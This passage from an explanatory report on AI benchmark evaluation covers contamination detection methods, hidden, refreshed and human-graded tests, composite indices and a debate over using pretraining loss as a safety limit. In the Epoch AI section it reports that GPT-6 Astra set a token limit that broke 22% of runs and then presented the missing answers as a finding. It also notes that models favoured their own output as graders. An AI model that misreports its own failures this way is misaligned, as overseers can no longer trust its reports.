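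In a sentence of ten tokens with k set to 20, only the two least likely tokens count. Suppose these are an unusual name and a number. If the model gives them probabilities of 1% and 2%, the score is about −4.3. If it has memorised the sentence and gives them 20% and 30%, the score is about −1.4. The checker then needs a threshold between the two, usually set using texts known to be inside or outside the model's training data. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each probability for how predictable the text is at that point. *Gap-K%* (2026) instead uses the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

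*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) introduced the order test, which needs no such threshold. A benchmark's items usually sit in a file in some arbitrary order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned that order along with the items. The checker computes the probability the model assigns to the whole text in its published order, then does the same for 99 random shuffles of the items. If the model never saw the file, each of the 100 orders has the same chance of being the most probable. The published order would then beat all 99 shuffles only 1% of the time, so a test in which it does has a p-value of 0.01.

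A whole benchmark is often too long to fit in a model's context window, and getting a very small p-value would take thousands of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the test into sections. For each section, they subtract the average log-probability of several shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. If the model hasn't seen the test, these differences should average zero, and a t-test shows whether their average is too far above zero to be chance. Suppose 50 sections have an average difference of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The average is 2.8 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

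The main strength of the order test is its known false-alarm rate, but that rate is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. If a test runs from easy to hard, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the test. Fu and colleagues doubt that coding and reasoning tests meet this condition. The order test also misses items that appeared in the training data one by one, such as in forum posts, or in a shuffled file.

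### CoDeC

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) is a newer method that checks a whole dataset. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that seeing one example from a dataset usually helps a model predict another. For instance, reading one GSM8K problem helps it predict the style and vocabulary of the next. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with what it has memorised.

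The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the average log-probability of an item's tokens when the model reads the item alone.
2. Put another random item from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again.
3. Record whether the second number is lower than the first.
4. Repeat this for every item. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which the extra example made the model less confident.

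If the example lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, partly because examples from a very varied dataset don't help with its other items. They therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. A sample of 100 items was enough for a stable score.

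On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets that a model had seen from those it hadn't with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for the model's plain prediction error, which is closely related to perplexity. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen dataset gets a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

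But a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text, so it is useful for finding reworded copies and close imitations that an n-gram search would miss. It can't tell whether a model trained on a benchmark's practice questions or on the test.

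### Asking the model to finish the question

Someone who can see only a model's answers can check by giving the model the first part of a test item and asking for the rest. In their study of Qwen2.5 and random rewards, Wu and colleagues cut each question off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, let the model continue with its most likely words, and counted how often it reproduced the missing text exactly.

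| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The comparisons with newer tests and a second model make this evidence strong. A model that sees 80% of a question can sometimes guess the rest, as Llama did for more than a sixth of the MATH-500 questions. But guessing can't explain why Qwen completed over half of the MATH-500 questions from the first 60% but none of the LiveMathBench questions.

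Wu and colleagues also gave Qwen the first 60% of each question and checked whether its continuation contained the right answer. It did for 53.6% of MATH-500 questions and 2.0% of LiveMathBench questions. A model can't normally solve a problem without reading all of it, so most of those MATH-500 answers must have come from memory.

### One model questions another

A fixed prompt may fail to bring out something a model remembers. In its February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the original fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply. It could also write the opening words of the other model's answer.

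After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second judge checked every case rated "strong" for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models recalled details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames and the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 recalled a short piece of one task description and the exact condition the fix added.

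OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests required something the task description left out. For example, one task required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django, the project the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

These examples don't prove that the models trained on the benchmark, because the fixes are part of public projects and a model could have learned them from the projects' own code or release notes. The source makes little difference to the score, since the model has seen the answer either way. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI published examples but not how often they occurred, so nobody can calculate how many points memorization added. When OpenAI ran the same check on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced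 a complete fix.

### A twin test

All the methods so far test for exposure or memory. A twin test, a new set of items that closely matches the old one, can measure how much of the score is inflated. If a model has memorized the old items, it should do worse on the twin.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a twin for GSM8K. The team at Scale AI had people write 2,108 problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped those where the answers differed. After a further quality check, the team selected problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models. This left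 1,205 problems in the final set, GSM1k.

The team then tested whether the two sets were equally hard:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the odd one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 from GSM1k.
- Two models whose training data dates from before GSM8K's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, each did about equally well on both sets.

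Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with inflated scores could do real arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination was probably only part of the cause. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. One of the models with the largest drops gave the test's text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or a team may choose whichever version of its model scores best on GSM8K. Either practice would inflate the score without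 the model seeing the test.

### Calculating the inflation

A drop on the twin can also mean that the new items are harder. To correct for this, the checker can run a clean reference model, ideally one of similar ability that finished training before the old test came out. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items in each set:

| | Old test | Twin test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
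| Clean reference model | 82% | 80% | 2 points |

The reference model can't have memorised anything, so its two-point difference suggests that the old test is slightly easier. The rest of the suspect's drop is the estimated inflation:

inflation = (90 − 80) − (82 − 80) = 8 points

Each of the four scores has its own sampling error. With independent scores, the standard error of the result is

SE = √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20)/1,000)

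which is about 2.4 points, so the 95% margin is about 4.6 points. The inflation is somewhere between 3.4 and 12.6 points. Both models answered the same items, so comparing their results item by item would probably narrow this range.

Without contamination, the suspect model would have scored about 82% on the old test, failing 18% of the items. Memorization therefore raised its score by 8 points, which means it correctly answered 44% of the items it would otherwise have failed. That would require widespread exposure to the test, so the checker has reason to look for that exposure with another method.

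This calculation doesn't work for small tests. With 198 items in each set, as in GPQA Diamond, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the same eight-point inflation could be due to chance. With 30 items, as in AIME, the margin would be about 27 points.

### Dates and altered items

Writing a twin of a test takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. Items published after the cutoff can't have been in that data. In the research that Ravaut and colleagues summarise, language models were more likely to beat a trivial baseline on datasets from before their cutoff than on later ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did better on older coding problems that were present on GitHub. But another study found that models don't always do worse on coding problems from after the cutoff.

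Newer problems may be harder or easier than older ones. If a reference model whose training ended before either group appeared has the same score gap between the two groups, the gap comes from difficulty.

Checkers can also alter the old items by changing the numbers, rewording the question or rearranging the answer options. Moving the right answer from C to A will expose a model that remembers only the letter, but not one that remembers the text of the answer. Rewording can also miss a model that remembers the answer, because the answer stays the same. Changing the numbers changes the answer but may make the arithmetic harder, so this comparison needs a reference model as well. Zhang and colleagues add that computer-generated variants of a problem cover only a tiny part of what a newly written test can cover.

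### How often the detectors are wrong

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and found that the methods depend on eight assumptions, such as "a model gives seen text a higher probability than unseen text". Their own experiments and earlier studies showed that six of the eight can fail. The other two were hard to test because they need very specific conditions.

The experiments used up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each of many datasets and tested whether they could be told apart one text at a time. For text from the main phase of training, called pretraining, perplexity, Min-K% and two other kinds of measure all had AUCs close to 50%. On scientific papers, for example, the model Pythia-6.9B had an average perplexity of 7.9 on seen texts and 8.0 on unseen ones. It was trained on each seen text only once or twice among hundreds of gigabytes, which apparently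 had too little effect for these measures to detect.

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and sometimes leaves a clear trace. On one medical dataset, perplexity separated seen from unseen texts with an AUC of 99.4%, but on another dataset with the same model, the AUC was only about 60%.

CoDeC scored 99.9% on an easier task than the ones that produced near-chance results. It judged whole datasets, and its seen and unseen datasets were different kinds of text. The unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news, while the seen ones were parts of large training collections. A detector can score well on such a comparison just by recognising the kind of text.

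Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested the contamination detector CoDeC on four Pythia models. They used samples the models had trained on, from a large text collection called The Pile, and samples from the same sources that the models had never seen. CoDeC flagged every sample, including the unseen ones.

Another method, LLM Dataset Inference, did much better, getting 28 of 32 correct. It combines many weak signals, such as perplexity, to test whether the suspect items look more familiar to the model than a reference set of unseen ones. But the reference set has to be just like the suspect set. Many benchmarks come with practice items for training, and Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test items as the reference for its practice items. Dataset Inference then wrongly indicated that three versions of the open model OLMo 2 had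 been trained on the practice items of MMLU and DROP. This probably happened because the practice and test items differ in style or difficulty.

A third method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has a language model write the reference set. When the model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its text was so easy to tell from real text that the comparison was useless, and 12 of 32 results were correct. With far more data, 23 were correct, but few benchmarks are big enough to provide that much.

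Across all 335 tests, the three methods were right 201 times, or 60%. That is low, since always answering "not trained" would have been right half the time in the experiment with The Pile. The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that a record of the training data is still the best evidence.

### What reinforcement learning does to the signals

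Most leading models now go through reinforcement learning, which weakens many contamination detectors. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* fine-tuned a model on test questions with worked solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on clean problems. The average AUC of a simple detector based on the model's prediction error fell from 75% before the reinforcement learning to 61% after it, and close to chance with more training.

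The contaminated model's scores stayed inflated even after detectors could no longer identify the contamination. After both stages, it averaged 45.6% on six tests, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data. The gap had been 8.8 points before reinforcement learning, so more than half of it remained. The detectors failed because they rely on a difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions, and that difference had nearly disappeared.

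Test questions can also enter training during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that earlier training stages make a given text more probable, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model for reaching a right answer in its own words. No particular text has to become more likely, so Min-K% and similar methods have little to detect. The paper proposes Self-Critique, which compares the model's original reasoning with a second attempt that follows a critique. The two attempts differ more on questions that the model hasn't trained on. *LaRA* (2026) looks for signs of contamination in the model's internal activity. This requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

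Contamination during reinforcement learning may do less harm. In the fragility study, a short period of reinforcement learning on the test questions didn't raise scores compared with clean training. Developers often train for much longer, though, so the result may not hold for their models.

### Why a negative result doesn't clear a model

Detectors miss many contaminated models. Zarzecki and colleagues tested one detector, Dataset Inference, on seven medical models trained on the training set of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and it missed the training in every one.

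Suppose a detector catches 30% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that half of all models are contaminated. If it flags a model, the chance that the model is contaminated rises from 50% to 86%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 42%.

Each method also detects only one kind of trace. The order test works only if the model saw the questions in the file's original order, and a completion test works only if it saw the original wording. Both tests may miss a model that learned the answer from a reworded question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

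A twin test is the most useful check when the result is negative, because it can put an upper limit on how much seeing the test inflated the model's score. If the estimated inflation is 0 points with a margin of error of 2, the model may have seen the test, but this probably added no more than 2 points to its score.

### A procedure for an outsider

1. Compare the test's release date with the model's training cutoff. If the test is newer, check whether its source material is too, since a fix or an exam may have been online for years.
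2. Read what the developer has published about its filters, and search the training data if it is open.
3. Show the model the first 60% of about 100 items and count exact completions. Do the same with a newer test and with another model, to find out how often a guess succeeds.
4. If you can read token probabilities, run the order test and CoDeC. Compare the CoDeC score with those of several other models on the same test.
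5. Write a twin test or alter the old items, and run a clean reference model on both versions. Calculate the inflation and its margin of error. If you can afford only one step, choose this one.
6. Report the access you had, the texts you used to set any threshold, how often the method raises false alarms, and the time between the test's release and the model's cutoff. If you find nothing, write that you found no evidence of contamination and give the largest inflation that your results can't rule out.

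### A procedure for a developer

1. Before training, list every test whose score you plan to publish, including translations and copies under other names.
2. Search the data for every stage of training, including fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning problems and text that other models wrote. Start with n-grams, continue with embeddings, and have a model or a person read the closest matches.
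3. Remove the matches and keep a record of them, with the rules and thresholds you used.
4. Run CoDeC on early versions of the model. In one model that Zawalski and colleagues followed, the scores for its training datasets rose sharply within the first 2% of training, early enough to fix the data and start again.
5. After training, compare the scores on matched and unmatched items, and use a reference model to check that the two groups are equally hard.
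6. Test the finished model on newly written items, because the searches can miss reworded copies.
7. Publish the share of items with a match and the score with and without them. If you find a leak after the release, correct the score.

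## Do hidden, refreshed and human-graded tests hold up better?

Hidden and refreshed tests are less vulnerable to leaked answers, and human graders catch faults that automatic tests miss. But these tests cost more than a public exam, most are harder for outsiders to check, and models can saturate them too.

### Hidden tests and canary strings

The makers of a hidden test keep its items off the internet, run the models themselves and publish only the scores. But to test a closed model, they have to send the questions to its developer's servers and trust the developer, which could save the questions and pay experts to answer them.

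In early 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Secrecy doesn't stop saturation either. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest version, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

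Private material is expensive, which keeps hidden tests small. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from real businesses and built ten tasks from it. It tested eight combinations of model and harness, running each combination eight times per task, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, or 31 of its 80 runs. The margin of error on that score would be about 11 points if all ten tasks were equally hard, but about 30 points if each task always had the same result, because the repeats would then add no information. Outsiders also can't inspect the tests for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

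A canary string is an easier way to protect a public test. The test's maker puts a long random code in every file, so that developers who filter their training data can drop any file that contains it. The code can also reveal a leak, because a model that can recite it was trained on text containing it. That text may have been a discussion of the code, though, and not the test itself.

The method works only if developers search their training data for the code and every copy of the test includes it. People who paste a question into a forum usually leave the code out. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, had a canary string, but OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that parts of BIG-bench had ended up in the training data by mistake, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

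### Refreshed tests

A benchmark's makers can keep replacing its questions instead of hiding them. LiveBench takes new questions from sources such as recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training cutoff. In the original LiveCodeBench study, a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems that one site published after the model's release than on the site's earlier problems.

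Changing the questions also changes how hard the test is. Suppose model A scores 70% on the March questions and model B scores 74% on the June questions. An evaluator can compare them by running an older model on both sets. If the older model scores 60% in March and 66% in June, the June questions are about 6 points easier for that model. Subtracting those 6 points from B's score gives about 68%, which is 2 points below A's.

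That correction adds noise. With 1,000 questions in each set and independent scores, the margin of error on the corrected gap is about 6 points, which is too wide to tell which model is better. The older model must also still be available and must not have seen either set. Running both new models on the June questions is simpler, but it means paying for new runs whenever the questions change.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) surveys tests that change over time and finds no standard criteria for judging them. Developers can therefore call a leaderboard "live" without showing that its new questions are as sound or as difficult as the old ones.

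### Generated variants

A program can change the details of many old questions at once. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, to test whether a model could still solve them.

The researchers also added irrelevant details. In a problem about how many kiwis a man had picked over three days, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Such additions lowered the scores of 2024 models by up to 65%. The altered problems test attention as well as arithmetic, so a drop doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original.

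Generated items are easy to produce, but they give less information than the same number of independent items. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 items from only 100 templates, so they are no more independent than DROP's questions about a shared passage. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 items give about as much information as 196 independent ones. For a score of 80%, that raises the margin of error from 1.1 to 5.6 percentage points. A mistake in a template also affects all 50 items made from it.

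### Professional work graded by people

Two well-known benchmarks use work that somebody would normally pay for, and people grade the results.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects from 23 fields |
| Source | Experienced professionals, who based the tasks on their own work | Projects that freelancers had completed for pay |
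| What graders decide | Which of two unlabelled results is better, the professional's or the model's | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Score | Share of comparisons that the model wins or ties | Share of projects accepted |

In GDPval, the graders work in the occupation each task comes from. A score near 50% means they preferred the model's work about as often as the professional's, not that the model can do half the job. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with just under 50%. OpenAI noted that it did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Experts, like Arena's voters, may therefore give some credit for appearance.

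When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%) acceptably. They rated the work as below professional standard in 45.6% of the failures and as incomplete in 35.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported completion rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

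The margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the rise. But the harness changed along with the model, and an agent would have fixed some of the early failures just by learning to hand in every file.

Graders' judgement also matters more as agents' scores rise. When agents fail almost every project, graders mostly agree even by chance. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree on 95% of them, but if they each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree on only 52%. The ceiling is also uncertain, because a second freelancer's work might not always match the first's. If graders would accept 80% of a second freelancer's projects, 41.3% would already be about half of human performance.

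Human grading is slow. If three people spend half an hour on each of the 240 projects, grading one model takes 360 hours of work. A developer can run an exam after every change to a model, but can't repeat this grading that often.

Brand and Burnham (2026) review both benchmarks and a similar one, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater practical usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client needs. Even a near-perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replace the whole profession.

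The choice of tasks also affects what the score means. GDPval draws on the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider this a mistake for anyone tracking the best models, because much ordinary work doesn't justify those models' price. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, biology and law and leaves out government and real estate. It has 206 tasks, and the best model scored 12% at launch. The score doesn't measure what share of the economy's work models can do, but the benchmark may stay useful for ranking leading models longer than one based on ordinary office work.

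### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing charts. The October 2026 round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric of what Epoch AI expects from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

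Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failed task in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. An overall rubric score can include credit for a tidy report even when an error like this ruins the result.

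In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so using them as graders would probably have given them higher scores.

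Whether the 17-point lead is more than chance depends on how much the gap between the models varied from task to task. With 11 tasks, as in October, a standard deviation of about 20 points would give a margin of error of about 13 points. A standard deviation of 30 points would give a margin of about 20, and one or two unusual tasks could account for the whole lead.

The result is good evidence that two models with similar index scores can differ on a particular employer's work, but weak evidence about which would do better elsewhere, because the tasks and standards come from one small research organisation. Epoch AI also removes tasks once models can do them. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try. If models fail all the remaining tasks, that is partly because of how Epoch AI chooses them.

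### Composite indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, and its makers can add new tests as old ones saturate. The two best-known indexes do this differently.

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. The run cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task, but the score doesn't include cost or time.

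The weights in a combined score can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 90% in mathematics and 60% in software, while another scores 70% and 75%. With equal weights, the first leads 75 to 72.5. If software counts double, the second leads 73.3 to 70. A saturated test also takes up weight without separating the models, and one contaminated test can distort the total, as GPQA Diamond did in Soofi S's Capability Index.

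The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope a for each benchmark, so that the expected scores fit the observed ones as closely as possible:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope describes how quickly scores rise with ability. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that a model doesn't need to take every test. Here is an invented example in which both slopes are 1:

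| Model | Ability | Old test, difficulty 0 | New test, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Middle | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Newest | 4 | 98% | 73% |

Even if the older model took only the old test and the newest took only the new one, the middle model's scores on both tests would put all three models on one scale. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

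A faulty test can still distort the ability estimates. Suppose 7% of the old test's answer keys are wrong, so that a flawless model scores 93%. The formula converts 93% to an ability of only 2.6, which lowers the estimate for a very strong model unless the calculation allows for the ceiling. The links between tests can also be too weak. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added many private benchmarks, but so few results connect the private tests to the public ones that scores on its index and Epoch's aren't comparable.

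One number also doesn't show differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166. The model hadn't changed, so Epoch AI had presumably recalculated the index with new data. The uncertainty is larger than such gaps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

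Indices can also rank models differently. Improvado, a marketing analytics company, compared the same two models and found them tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Astra scored higher on Epoch AI's index. When the gap is this small, scores for the kind of work a reader cares about are more useful.

### Can text prediction replace benchmarks?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that needs no questions or graders. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare how well their models predict text and use the results to inform shared safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

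log-perplexity = average of −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, a value of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and 0.76 to one of 2.1.

OpenAI tests its models on its own code because staff know it isn't public, according to a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes. If the code were public, a change that only made the model better at memorising could look like progress.

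Pachocki's case depends on a link between loss and ability. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to the report, models below 0.8 showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and one at about 0.76 solved a series of open mathematical problems. Loss can also keep falling after an exam has saturated. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

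Developers could therefore agree on a series of limits and promise not to pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would catch an improvement in pretraining even if nobody had yet written a test for the resulting abilities.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. A Chinese blog post, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), reports figures from the reply that illustrate the problem. The ability figures come from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

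| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to game and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Anthropic also objected that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

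Pachocki had already conceded some of this, including that step-by-step reasoning can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss. Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because the companies use different data and split text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the same objections but still considers the measure highly useful, at first mainly for tracking one company's models over time.

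Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on loss would miss. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as those of the best open models (range 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It may not hold, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

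Gaming is a bigger problem when loss is used as a safety limit than when it is used to measure progress. A company can stay under a limit just by making its model look worse at prediction, whereas to get a good score it has to improve the model or cheat with the test data. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Loss is therefore more trustworthy when nothing depends on it, and a safety limit would also need tests of the finished model.

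### When to revise or retire a benchmark

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, developers often retire a benchmark just by no longer mentioning it, as they did with MMLU. This can also hide a bad result, so written rules for retiring benchmarks are better.

Outside reviews can help decide when to apply them. Of eight benchmarks in Epoch AI's October reviews, one was rated "Verified", three were flawed, and four had too little information for a verdict. Replacing a benchmark is harder than dropping it. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful tests of the best models.

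These rules follow from the failures described so far:

1. **Set the triggers in advance.** Before releasing a benchmark, state what share of faulty items or what kind of tie between the top models will lead to a revision.
2. **Repair faulty items under a new version number.** Run several older models on both versions, so that readers can tell a better model from an easier test.
3. **Replace leaked items and correct the published scores.** If you can't tell which items leaked, stop using the benchmark to compare models that may have seen them.
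4. **Keep a stagnated benchmark.** The top models are tied, but a better one could still pull ahead.
5. **Stop ranking leading models on a saturated benchmark.** It can still separate smaller models and show whether an update has made a model worse.
6. **Change an index openly.** When you replace a component, publish the old and new totals for the same models.
7. **Replace a saturated safety test before dropping it.** It can still identify a model that lacks the dangerous ability, but a high score on it is no evidence of safety.
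8. **Publish the reason for retirement and keep the items and results available.** Others can then check whether the change favoured a particular developer.
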